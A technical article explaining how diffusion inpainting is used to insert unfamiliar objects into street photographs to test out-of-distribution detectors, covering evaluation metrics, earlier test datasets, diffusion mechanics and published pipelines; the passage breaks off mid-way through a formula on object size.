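# Diffusion inpainting as a source of test objects for out-of-distribution detectors, and how its edits fail

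## Why detectors of unfamiliar objects are tested on edited scenes

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags objects of kinds absent from a vision model's training. Most work on such detectors for street scenes is aimed at automated driving, where the camera may pick up a stray animal or a lost tyre that no training label covers. Testing a detector requires pictures that contain such objects. Since about 2023, some researchers have made these pictures by editing real photographs. They mask part of a photograph and use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to paint something new into the masked region.

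In a hypothetical test, a tester masks a parked car in a street photograph and prompts an inpainting model to paint "a sheep" in its place. The detector learned from street data with labels for cars, pedestrians and bicycles, but not sheep. It passes if it flags the sheep as unknown and fails if it reports a pedestrian or nothing at all. Published tests are similar. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) replaced objects on the road with animals and household items. In *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) painted sheep and other objects onto free stretches of road.

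*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2004 figure of 25,000 crashes a year from road debris in the United States. But any particular object is rare in recorded traffic, and putting one in front of moving cars is dangerous.

### Known classes and outliers

An in-distribution (ID) object belongs to one of the classes that the model under test learned to recognise, while an outlier belongs to none of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) number the known classes from 1 to *n* and give every outlier the same extra label, *n* + 1. Whether something is an outlier therefore depends on the model. A sheep is an outlier for a model trained on Cityscapes, a widely used set of European street photographs, but an ID object for a model trained on Pascal VOC, a general photo collection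 with a sheep class.

An object is not an anomaly just because it looks unusual. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) excludes a car in a novel colour from its definition of an anomaly, because it is still a car. The same is true of a familiar car at night or in fog. Researchers use the term covariate shift for familiar classes under changed conditions. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) uses separate sets of generated images for covariate shift (weather, darkness and Indian roads) and for unknown objects.

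Some class boundaries are fuzzy. Chan and colleagues give cars, vans and rickshaws as an example, and they added a second task in which any object on the road counts as a target, known or unknown. A tester who edits scenes can avoid this problem more easily by inserting an object that is clearly outside the known classes, such as a sheep rather than a rickshaw.

### Images, pixels and boxes

OOD detectors are of three kinds. Some give the whole image a single score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues object in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) that an image can be ordinary everywhere except in one region, and a vehicle could not locate the sheep from a high score for the whole street. Other detectors perform anomaly segmentation, which means they score every pixel and produce a map on which the sheep should stand out. Box detectors draw a rectangle around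 each object they find and attach a label or a score to it.

A pixel scorer always returns a number for the sheep's pixels, and that number enters the results even though it may be far too low. A box detector first proposes boxes and discards those below a confidence threshold. In many systems, a separate function then rates the remaining boxes as known or unknown. If no box on the sheep remains, that function cannot flag the sheep as unknown, and the output is the same as for an empty road. Ordinary training encourages this because, as Ilyas and colleagues explain, objects without a label in the training photographs count as background, so the detector learns to leave them out.

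Detectors often draw no box around an unfamiliar object. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) ran Faster R-CNN, a standard box detector, on a popular benchmark of outlier images. A version trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the images in one outlier set. Ilyas and colleagues retrained *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a method designed to rate each predicted box as ID or OOD, and ran it on photographs of road obstacles, where it found 16 of 557 obstacles.

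### The metrics

To turn a detector's score into a decision, someone must pick a threshold above which an object counts as unknown. Most metrics summarise performance over many thresholds.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary example. Guessing gives 50%. When outliers are scarce, a detector can have a high AUROC even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose the sheep covers 1,000 pixels of a million, and at some threshold the detector flags 95% of the sheep and 5% of everything else. Its AUROC is then at least 90%, but it has flagged 950 sheep pixels and 49,950 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged pixels are sheep.

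**AUPRC**, the area under the precision–recall curve, exposes this. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector catches:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed outliers)

On a simulated dataset, the best method of Hendrycks and colleagues had an AUROC of 89.3% but an AUPRC of only 10.6%. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), Blum, Sarlin and colleagues rejected AUROC for this reason and ranked methods by precision and recall. AUPRC is hard to compare across datasets, however, because a random scorer's AUPRC roughly equals the outliers' share of the pixels. Going by the pixel counts of Chan and colleagues, that share is under 1% for one of the street datasets below and about 14% for another, so the same AUPRC can be impressive on the first and poor on the second. Loiseau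 and colleagues report two versions of the metric, AUPR-out, which treats outliers as the class to detect, and AUPR-in, which treats the ordinary scene as that class.

Large objects also dominate scores based on pixel counts, so Chan and colleagues count connected regions as well and combine precision and recall over regions into an F1 score. On one dataset, their strongest method reached a pixel-level AUPRC of 85.5% but a region-level F1 of only 34.5%.

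**FPR95**, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always specify which one they use.

- With outliers as the positive class, the threshold is wherever the detector catches 95% of outliers, and FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels or objects that set off false alarms. Hendrycks, Blum, Chan and their colleagues use this version.
- With ID objects as the positive class, the threshold is wherever the detector accepts 95% of ID objects, and FPR95 is the share of outliers that it accepts along with them. This is the version that goes with the threshold of Du and colleagues.

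The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different values for the same detector. Suppose 90% of outliers score above every ID object, while the scores of the other 10% are distributed exactly like those of ID objects. A threshold that catches 95% of outliers must sit at the median ID score, so it flags half of all ID objects, and FPR95 is 50%. Under the other definition, the threshold accepts 95% of ID objects. It therefore also accepts 95% of the outliers that score like ID objects, which is 9.5% of all outliers, so FPR95 is 9.5%.

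For box detectors, the usual protocol computes both AUROC and FPR95 from predicted boxes alone, so Montoya and colleagues point out that an outlier the detector ignores doesn't worsen either score. In the set where 59% of images had no box, the published scores were based on the other 41% or so. They add the recall of unknown objects and a normalised open-set error, which is the share of annotated outliers that the detector reports as a known class. Together, these two metrics distinguish outliers that the detector ignores from those it mistakes for a known class, such as a sheep labelled "pedestrian".

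**Average precision (AP)** for boxes counts misses too. It needs a rule for when a predicted box has found the object, and the rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and annotated boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. A box that contains the whole sheep but is twice as large as its annotation has an IoU of 0.5. Mütze and colleagues count a hit only above 0.5, so this box would just fail. AP then summarises precision and recall over all confidence levels. AP50 uses the 0.5 threshold, AP75 demands 0.75, and the stricter figure usual in object detection averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The choice makes a large difference: the best detector of Ilyas and colleagues scored 87.5% on road obstacles at 0.5 and 61.7% at 0.75. (Papers on pixel scoring also use "average precision" for the area under the precision–recall curve, with no boxes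 involved.)

### Where test objects came from before diffusion models

The easiest way to make test scenes was to paste in cut-out objects. For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues cut objects of twelve classes, including sheep, from Pascal VOC photographs and pasted them at random sizes and positions onto Cityscapes scenes. This produced 1,000 hidden test images and 30 public ones. They matched the objects to the general look of the target photographs but did not adapt shadows or lighting, which would have required 3D models. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that hard edges, odd orientation and inconsistent light reveal the object, so a detector can succeed by detecting signs of pasting. Blum and colleagues had foreseen this problem and included real photographs in the benchmark to catch methods that respond to the editing.

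Those photographs came from Lost and Found, a staged dataset. Pinggera and colleagues put objects such as a pallet and a football on real streets and filmed them from a car. They used 37 types of obstacle in 13 settings and annotated 2,104 frames. Because the objects were physically there, the images contain no traces of pasting for a detector to find. The dataset's weakness is variety, since only nine of the 35 objects in the test portion are missing from the training portion. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) also lists humans among its object categories. Chan and colleagues complain that the labels treat children and bicycles as anomalies although Cityscapes contains both, and Blum and colleagues removed those sequences from their version.

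A third group of researchers took test photographs from the web. In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) built the RoadAnomaly dataset from 60 photographs of animals, rocks, lost tyres and other objects on or near roads, and outlined the objects by hand. Chan and colleagues dropped its weaker images, corrected labels and added 68 photographs to make RoadAnomaly21, which has 100 images and 26 types of anomaly. Their benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, also has an obstacle track of 327 images, with stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road. Web photographs show real anomalies in real places, but few come from a camera on a car, so viewpoint and object size differ from the training data. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), another survey, considers the original RoadAnomaly too small and too mixed to be more than a supplementary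 test.

To build StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues inserted 250 object models into a driving simulator and rendered 1,500 test scenes, with the engine handling light and orientation. Development took several months, and they concede that sizes and positions are not always natural. They trained their own models on other simulated towns, so the test scenes resembled the training data. For a model trained on real photographs, the whole image is unfamiliar, not just the inserted object.

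De Jorge and colleagues compared these sources on four criteria before presenting POC, their inpainting pipeline. A test set should stay close to the training photographs (no domain shift), look realistic, allow new objects on demand, and be easy to set up.

| Test set | Source of objects | No domain shift | Realism | New objects on demand | Low set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | pasted cut-outs | good | bad | medium | medium |
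| Lost and Found | staged objects | medium | good | bad | bad |
| RoadAnomaly | web photographs | bad | good | bad | bad |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | web and staged photographs | bad | good | bad | bad |
| StreetHazards | simulation | bad | medium | medium | bad |
| POC | diffusion inpainting | good | medium | good | good |

These ratings are qualitative and should be read as the judgments of the group that made the images in the last row. Even so, the group rated its own images only "medium" for realism. The case for inpainting rests on the other three columns, because the background remains a photograph from the right camera and adding a new object requires only one new prompt.

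Experiments support the criterion of no domain shift. De Jorge and colleagues inserted the same 25 classes of outlier into Cityscapes, Indian street scenes, and scenes with bad weather or darkness. The AUPRC of one detector, Mask2Anomaly after fine-tuning on pasted objects, was 93.9% on Cityscapes, 85.5% on the Indian scenes and 72.8% in bad weather or darkness. Outlier pixels kept their high scores across datasets, but the scores of ordinary pixels rose under unfamiliar conditions. A low result on web photographs may therefore be partly due to unfamiliar conditions in the photographs. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) instead introduces a benchmark that deliberately combines varied weather with varied anomalies, on the view that an open world contains both. De Jorge and colleagues argue in effect that vehicles will operate where the training data covers the conditions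 well. Adding an object while keeping the rest of the scene the same is a better way to find out why a detector failed, and editing can do this if the edit comes out as intended.

### What an edited scene has to get right

An edited photograph has no human record of what it contains, so the tester knows only the prompt and the mask and has to infer the rest. The parked-car scene is a valid test only if four conditions hold.

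An edited scene must contain the object that the inpainting model was asked to add. If the model was asked for a sheep but painted bare road, a detector that reports nothing is correct, yet its response is counted as a miss.

The new object must lie outside the detector's known classes. If the inpainting model replaces a car with another car, the test penalizes a detector that correctly labels it "car", because the expected label is "unknown". Checking only whether the region contains an object would not reveal this error.

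The annotation has to fit the inpainted object. If a sheep replaces a car and fills only 40% of the car's old box, but the tester keeps that box, a perfect box around the sheep has an IoU of 0.4. This is below the usual threshold, so the detection counts as both a missed outlier and a false alarm. For a detector that scores pixels, the other 60% of the box is road mislabeled as an outlier.

The edit should change nothing except the sheep and its effects on the scene, such as a shadow on the asphalt. It should not shift a lane marking or smooth a patch of road, but de Jorge and colleagues saw their inpainting model alter both textures and markings. If a detector flags an altered patch, the tester will count a false alarm because the patch is still annotated as ordinary road. The detector may also flag the sheep because of the altered patch around it, and the tester will then count a success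 that a real sheep would not have produced.

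## How a diffusion model repaints part of an image

An inpainting model combines the photograph, the mask and the prompt to replace the parked car with a sheep. The way it uses the photograph and the mask as it removes noise step by step largely determines how much of the car remains and whether the street around it changes.

### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns from real images to which the training program has added noise. For this purpose an image is a long list of numbers, x_0, and the noise is an equally long list of random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. At step t the program mixes the two:

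x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · noise

The number a_t is close to 1 at the first step, where the image is almost clean, and falls towards 0 at the last, usually step 1,000. A noise schedule sets how fast it falls. Each step adds noise with a small variance β, and a_t is the product of 1 − β over all steps up to t (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*).

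The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual noise, the objective that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, also use. A prediction of the noise is at the same time an estimate of the clean image, because solving the formula above for x_0 gives

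estimated x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · predicted noise) / √a_t

Lin and colleagues point out that, given pure noise, even an ideal network would predict the average of all the images that fit the prompt, which is a blur. The generator therefore moves only part of the way towards this estimate, then predicts again from the slightly cleaner image, typically repeating this a few dozen times. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so one prompt can produce many different sheep.

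### Latents, prompts and guidance

Running the network on every pixel is slow, so Rombach and colleagues first train an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the image into a small grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder network turns the latent back into pixels. Noising and denoising both happen on the latent, so x_0 in the formulas now stands for the compressed photograph. Stable Diffusion, the family of open models that grew out of this work, uses a grid with an eighth of the image's width and height and four numbers (channels) per cell, as *Lazy Diffusion Transformer for Interactive Image Editing* (2024) describes. A photograph of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, while its latent has 64 × 64 cells and 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer.

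The prompt enters through a mechanism called cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. At each location in the grid, the network compares a vector Q, computed from the image, with a key K for each word, and mixes the words' values V according to how well they match:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Every location in the mask can use information from the word "sheep" in this way, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

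Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without it (or with a negative prompt that names unwanted content), and extrapolates from one prediction past the other:

guided prediction = prediction without + w · (prediction with − prediction without)

The factor w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. At w = 7.5, the scale Lin and colleagues use, a number that is 0.2 in the prediction without the prompt and 0.3 in the prediction with it becomes 0.95. High scales improve the match with the prompt, but Lin and colleagues found that high scales can overexpose the image. In *Imagen Editor and EditBench*, Wang, Saharia and colleagues (2022) let the scale of Google's inpainting model oscillate between 1 and 30.

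Guidance can only amplify an existing difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. If the network paints much the same piece of road with or without "a sheep" in the prompt, that difference is small and a higher guidance scale has little effect.

### Two ways to respect a mask

An ordinary generator has no input for a mask, but a program can impose one from outside by overwriting part of the image at every step. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, start from pure noise over the whole image. After each denoising step they keep the network's output only inside the mask. Everywhere else they put back the original photograph, with as much noise as that step calls for. If m is 1 where the model may repaint and 0 elsewhere, then

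x_(t−1) = m · (network's output) + (1 − m) · (original, noised to step t − 1)

This works with any mask and needs no further training. However, the restored surroundings are not adjusted to fit what the network has just painted, so mismatches between the two parts keep appearing. In one of RePaint's examples, the filled area had a furry texture that matched the dog next to it but made no sense as part of the picture. Lugmayr and colleagues therefore add noise back to the combined image and repeat the denoising, so that the new content can adapt to the old. The benefit levelled off at about ten repetitions, and each one takes computing time.

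Blended Diffusion, an earlier method for edits with a text prompt, also replaces the unmasked area with a noised copy of the input, according to *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022). Its successor does the same with latents, after shrinking the mask to the size of the latent grid, according to *Blended Latent Diffusion under Attention Control for Real-World Video Editing* (2024).

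The alternative is to train a model for inpainting. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes Stable Diffusion's inpainting version, which receives the noisy latent, a latent of the photograph with the masked region blank, and the mask itself. That makes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 numbers per cell instead of 4. The network has the surroundings in clean form from the first step, whereas in RePaint they are heavily noised at first. Imagen Editor also takes the photograph and the mask as extra channels. Its developers set the weights of the new channels to zero at the start, so that training began from an unchanged text-to-image generator.

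The masks used in training affect how well such a model follows a prompt. During training, the network fills in a hidden part of a captioned image. A random mask often covers background or a corner of an object, which the network can complete from the surroundings without the caption. Wang, Saharia and colleagues argue that this teaches a model to ignore its prompt, and they saw the problem most with small masks and with masks that covered only part of an object. They instead used an object detector to choose masks that hide whole objects. In 68% of comparisons, human judges found that the resulting model matched the prompt better than the same model trained with random masks.

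Outlier tests are hard for a model that relies on the surroundings to fill a masked area, because nothing in a street suggests a sheep. The surroundings may even favour the car that was masked. Wang, Yu and colleagues list leftover shadows, similar objects nearby and the shape of the mask among the cues that can lead a model to recreate a hidden object, which is one way an edit can regenerate the original.

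### Denoising strength

The other way is to add noise to the original only up to an intermediate step and denoise from there. *SDEdit* (2021) introduced this technique for whole images and found that starting with more noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the input. Image-editing software usually lets the user choose the starting point with a setting between 0 and 1, called the denoising strength. With 1,000 training steps, a strength of 0.7 means starting at about step 700.

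How much of the car is left at that point follows from the noise schedule. Lin and colleagues give Stable Diffusion's as

β_t = (√0.00085 · (1 − i) + √0.012 · i)², with i = (t − 1) / 999

so β rises from 0.00085 at the first step to 0.012 at the last. Multiplying 1 − β over the first 700 steps gives a_700 ≈ 0.083. Its square root is 0.288, and the square root of 1 − 0.083 is 0.958:

x_700 = 0.288 · original + 0.958 · noise

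Carrying the multiplication on to step 1,000 reproduces the figure that Lin and colleagues report for the last step:

x_1000 = 0.068265 · original + 0.997667 · noise

| Strength | Starting step | Coefficient of the original | Coefficient of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 700 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

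A coefficient of 0.29 preserves more of a large object than one might expect, because the noise differs at random from cell to cell and averages out over an area, while the car's broad shape and colour do not. Suppose the car's latent has a value near 1 throughout a block of 10 × 10 cells, or 80 × 80 pixels. At step 700, the noise in any single cell is more than three times as strong as the car. Averaged over the block, the noise shrinks tenfold to about 0.096, while the car stays at 0.288, three times as strong as the noise. That is enough information for the network to paint another car of similar size and colour in the same place. At the last step, the car's 0.068 is weaker than the noise even after averaging over the block. Lin and colleagues explain that only the coarsest information remains at that step, such as the mean of each channel.

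At strength 1, some programs noise the original up to the last step, which leaves the coefficient of 0.07. Others start from pure noise, as in ordinary generation, so nothing of the original remains in the starting latent. The coefficient also depends on which steps the sampler uses. Lin and colleagues criticise common samplers that never reach the last step. With ten steps, these samplers use steps 1, 101 and so on up to 901. A program that noises the original to step 901 would keep a coefficient of about 0.12 at a nominal strength of 1.

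A purpose-built inpainting model still has this problem. It receives a photograph with the car blanked out, but at any strength below 1 the noisy latent also contains the car. *OSOR* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deliberately starts two inpainting models, SDXL-Inpainting and FLUX Fill, from a partly noised original because this makes it easier to train them to erase objects in a single step. If the model has not had such training, a tester who wants a sheep in the car's place has good reason to start from pure noise.

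Strength settings do not carry over from one model family to another. The FLUX models of the company Black Forest Labs mix image and noise along a straight line, as Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, set out:

z_t = (1 − t) · original + t · noise

Here t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.7 the original is 43% as strong as the noise, compared with 30% at step 700 in Stable Diffusion. At t = 1 the original's coefficient is exactly zero, whereas Stable Diffusion still has a coefficient of 0.07 at its last step.

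### What compression does to small objects and to the rest of the street

Stable Diffusion's latent has an eighth of the image's width and height, so a distant sheep of 40 × 24 pixels occupies 5 × 3 cells. The model encodes the sheep's head, legs and outline in 60 numbers. Newer transformer-based models can be coarser in one respect. For example, the model in the Qwen team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) processes cells in groups of 2 × 2, so its smallest unit covers 16 × 16 pixels. De Jorge and colleagues crop a square around the chosen region before inpainting, and enlarging such a crop gives a small object more cells.

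The mask also loses precision. Each cell of the latent grid covers a block of 8 × 8 pixels, and a yes-or-no mask must count the whole cell as inside or outside. Where the mask's edge crosses a block, the model therefore either repaints a strip of road or keeps a strip of the old car. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with a network that judges image patches on a coarse grid during training, and they gave each boundary patch a value equal to the fraction of its area that the mask covers.

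Compression also alters the parts of the photograph outside the area being edited. Batifol and colleagues encoded and decoded 4,096 photographs without editing them and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which higher values mean smaller errors.

| Autoencoder | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 25.0 dB |
| SDXL | 25.9 dB |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.6 dB |
| FLUX | 31.1 dB |

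On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, 25.0 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 14 levels per pixel, and 31.1 dB to about 7. FLUX's latent has 16 channels per cell instead of four, which helps reduce the error. In a separate comparison in the Qwen-Image report, Qwen's autoencoder scored 33.4 dB on photographs and FLUX's scored 32.8 dB. The gap was wider on images full of text, 36.6 dB to 32.7 dB, because the Qwen team trained its decoder on documents and posters.

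Overwriting the known region in latent space therefore protects the latent outside the mask, but not the pixels. Fine lettering is vulnerable, and writing on shop and traffic signs became illegible when De Jorge and colleagues tried to smooth their edits by running the finished scene through an image-to-image model with an empty prompt. Errors also build up when a tester adds several objects one at a time and re-encodes the scene for each. Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) repeatedly encoded and decoded images with the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder in *Déjà-VAE*, and the PSNR fell by 12.5 dB between the 5th and 25th passes.

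The usual remedy is to paste the original pixels back outside the mask after decoding:

final image = m · decoded image + (1 − m) · original photograph

After pasting, every pixel outside the mask is exactly as the camera recorded it. The pixels inside still contain errors, which the boundary can make visible. Wang, Yu and colleagues show that the autoencoder loses detail and shifts brightness and hue, and that the latents a model generates differ from those of real images, which shifts colours further. Because pasting leaves a seam where shifted colours meet original ones, they trained a decoder that adjusts the filled region to its surroundings.

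De Jorge and colleagues use a blurred outline of the new object as m instead of the inpainting mask. This restores the road up to the edge of the sheep, even inside the repainted region, and the gradual transition keeps some of the shadow or reflection that the model painted beside the sheep.

### Editing by instruction, without a mask

Some editors need no mask. The user supplies a photograph and a sentence such as "add a dog on the street", and the model determines which pixels to change. InstructPix2Pix (2023), an influential early example, was fine-tuned on artificial pairs of instructions and edited images.

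De Jorge and colleagues tried it while developing POC and found that it tended to modify existing things rather than add new ones. In their street scenes, new objects often replaced the manufacturer's logo on the bonnet of the recording car, visible at the bottom of the picture. When they cropped that part out, the model replaced other features, such as the edge of the pavement. The added objects tended to look unrealistic, and other regions changed as well. These observations come from example images in early experiments, without failure rates, but they explain why de Jorge and colleagues chose inpainting, because a mask determines where the new object can appear.

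The editing models of 2025 and 2026 have developed along both lines. FLUX.1 Fill replaces Stable Diffusion's network with a transformer and uses the straight-line noise formula, but it still receives the blanked photograph and the mask as extra channels, as Wang, Yu and colleagues describe.

FLUX.1 Kontext, from the same company, takes an instruction instead. Batifol and colleagues cut the latent of the photograph into small pieces called tokens and append them to the tokens of the image being generated. Position codes distinguish the two sets, and the network can use any part of the photograph while it generates any part of the new image. The developers started from a text-to-image model and trained it on millions of examples that relate one image to another. In early experiments, stacking the photograph as extra channels, as inpainting models do, worked less well. On the developers' own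 benchmark of 1,026 image-and-prompt pairs, 416 of them local edits, human judges ranked the larger versions of Kontext first for local editing.

Qwen-Image encodes the photograph twice. A vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, takes the photograph and the instruction and encodes what the scene contains. The autoencoder encodes the photograph's visual detail. The Qwen team found that the first encoding helped the model follow instructions and the second helped it preserve the original's appearance.

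Batifol and colleagues place Google's Gemini image generator and OpenAI's GPT-Image in a further group, proprietary systems inside multimodal language models, where users edit images through conversation. They say that editors in this group are slower and lower in quality if they generate an image piece by piece instead of denoising it, but Batifol and colleagues are competitors.

All these models came after POC's experiments with InstructPix2Pix, so the logo problem may not apply to them. But understanding an instruction better does not guarantee that an editor will leave the rest of the street unchanged, because an editor like Kontext generates the entire picture anew and uses the photograph only as a reference. Libman and colleagues found that FLUX.2 [klein], a more recent model in the FLUX family, gradually altered a photograph even when told to keep it unchanged. Small objects are a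 separate difficulty. *DLEBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing them, scores whether an editor finds and correctly changes the target separately from whether it preserves everything else.

Several groups have brought back a kind of mask by estimating it from the edit itself. *SR-Edit* (2026) builds on the observation that an instruction editor makes strong, coherent changes in the intended region and weak, scattered ones elsewhere. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) adds an estimate of the region to Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, and reports fewer unintended changes. Libman and colleagues separate the difference between the old and new latents into coarse and fine components and restore the components that changed little. Their correction assumes that the old and new images line up. If the editor has shifted or redrawn the street, restoring parts of the original can produce blocks or ghost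 images. With an inpainting mask, the tester can restore the original pixels outside the mask regardless of what the model painted there.

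## From a street scene to a labelled test image

An inpainting model only fills a masked region. To make a labelled test image, a program must also choose the region, crop the image around it, supply a prompt, paste the result back, blend it into the street scene and annotate the new object.

### One box through the whole pipeline

Loiseau and colleagues automated all of these steps and generated 23,040 images from Cityscapes photographs, which measure 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. Their program draws a square with a random side between a quarter and a half of the photograph's height, or 256 to 512 pixels, and places it at random in the lower three quarters of the photograph.

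Suppose the square box is 300 pixels wide and its top left corner lies 900 pixels from the left edge of the image and 600 from the top. The inpainting model needs some of the surrounding street as context, so the program crops a larger square with the same centre and 1.5 times the width. This crop is 450 pixels wide, which leaves a margin of 75 pixels on every side. The program enlarges the crop to 512 × 512 pixels, a size that suits Stable Diffusion 1.5. The box is now 341 pixels wide and covers about 43 × 43 of the 64 × 64 latent cells.

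The program fully noises the box and keeps the margin clean. It then denoises the box with the prompt "A photo of an [object]" at a high guidance scale of 15.

Next, the program uses Grounded-SAM, a combination of two models, to look for the new object in the 512-pixel crop. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, draws a box around whatever is named in a text prompt, and Segment Anything (SAM) traces the outline of the object in that box. Given the word "zebra", the pair should return the outline of the zebra.

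The program shrinks the crop back to 450 × 450 pixels, pastes it into the photograph and moves the outline with it. The crop's top left corner is at column 825 and row 525 of the photograph, so a point (x, y) in the crop ends up at

(825 + 450/512 · x, 525 + 450/512 · y)

A zebra that spans columns 110 to 390 of the crop therefore spans columns 922 to 1,168 of the photograph.

A visible seam can remain where the crop meets the photograph. To remove it, the program adds noise at a strength of 0.65 and denoises again, now at a guidance scale of 7.5. Loiseau and colleagues call this noise light, although at step 650 of Stable Diffusion's schedule the original has a coefficient of 0.34 and the noise 0.94. A large zebra would keep its place and colours, but its legs or ears could change. Grounded-SAM outlines the zebra in the crop from before this refinement, so the outline may not fit the finished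 zebra exactly. The paper's main text describes refining the entire picture, which would also repaint the rest of the street, but its appendix describes refining only the inpainted zone.

| | Smallest box | Example | Largest box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the box | 256 px | 300 px | 512 px |
| Share of the photograph | 3.1% | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| Side of the crop | 384 px | 450 px | 768 px |
| Scaling to 512 px | × 1.33 | × 1.14 | × 0.67 |
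| Side of the box after scaling | 341 px | 341 px | 341 px |
| Width of one latent cell in the photograph | 6 px | 7 px | 12 px |

Because the crop grows with the box, the model always paints the object into a region 341 pixels wide. If the box in the photograph is wider than that, the program has to enlarge the painted object when pasting it back. The box's side is equally likely to take any value from 256 to 512 pixels, so this happens for two thirds of the boxes. The largest boxes need a 1.5-fold enlargement, and the object can look softer than the street around it.

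### Object names and prompts

Loiseau and colleagues used 42 object names that are not among the classes of Cityscapes:

- **Animals (16):** cheetah, chimpanzee, dolphin, elephant, flamingo, giraffe, gorilla, hippopotamus, kangaroo, koala, lion, panda, penguin, polar bear, tiger, zebra
- **Furniture (6):** armchair, bench, chair, desk, sofa, table
- **Appliances and fittings (9):** arcade machine, bathtub, clock, computer, lamp, microwave, radiator, refrigerator, toilet
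- **Smaller items (8):** bag, book, bottle, box, mirror, pillow, plate, vase
- **Other (3):** baby, billboard, graffiti

An object whose name is missing from the class list can still belong to a known class. Cityscapes has a class for people, so a detector that labels a baby "person" is correct, but the annotation marks the baby as an outlier. Graffiti is a different problem, because it is paint on a surface and not an object in the vehicle's way.

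De Jorge and colleagues chose 25 outliers that could plausibly turn up on a road. Twelve are animals: cat, dog, flying bird, horse, skunk, sheep, crocodile, alligator, bear, llama, tiger and monkey. The other 13 are stroller, trolley, garbage bag, wheelie bin, suitcase, skateboard, cement mixer, and dumped chairs, sofas, furniture, mattresses, garbage and clothes. Some overlap, so there are slightly fewer than 25 distinct kinds of object. Each prompt is "A good photo of" followed by the name, and some names include a setting, such as "sofa dumped on the street".

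All three test sets also contain inpainted objects from six known classes, including cars and people, so that a detector cannot succeed by flagging everything synthetic.

Mütze and colleagues wanted stranger objects because they were testing open-vocabulary detectors, which are trained on a huge range of things. For one dataset, they joined up to four random nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, into a prompt ending in "hybrid". The resulting objects vary greatly and need not resemble anything that exists, so there is no sensible name for a program like Grounded-SAM to search for afterwards. The group could accept this because they mainly tested whether detectors found the object at all, using vague search prompts such as "object on the street".

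For another dataset, they asked ChatGPT for objects unusual in street scenes. The published list has 80 different names, 62 of them animals, from elephants to gerbils. The rest are mostly household items, along with a robot, a helicopter, a monster and a skateboard. Each inpainting prompt adds "high resolution, standing on the road" to the name. Ilyas and colleagues also got their 90 names from ChatGPT, and their list includes ordinary road debris such as tyres, cardboard, crates and styrofoam.

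### Where to put the object

A random box in the lower part of a street photograph may land on a wall or in a treetop. To avoid this, de Jorge and colleagues first give Grounded-SAM the prompt "the road" and then pick a region at a random position within the area it returns. The region's size is also random, within limits the user sets. The flying bird is the only object that may appear anywhere in the image.

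De Jorge and colleagues tested the benefit of guided placement by showing people pairs of edited images, one with guided and one with random placement, and asking which was more realistic. People preferred the guided image in 43% of cases and the random one in 18%, and in 39% the preference was unclear. Guided placement thus accounted for about 70% of the clear preferences. The researchers give two reasons why the difference is not larger. Road fills much of a Cityscapes photograph, so a random region often lands on it anyway. The model also paints a different object at each location, even from the same random seed, so people were comparing the objects as well as their positions.

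An object on the road can still be the wrong size for its distance. On a flat road, seen by a level camera, the height of an object in pixels should be

(row of its feet − row of the horizon) × (its real height / height of the camera)

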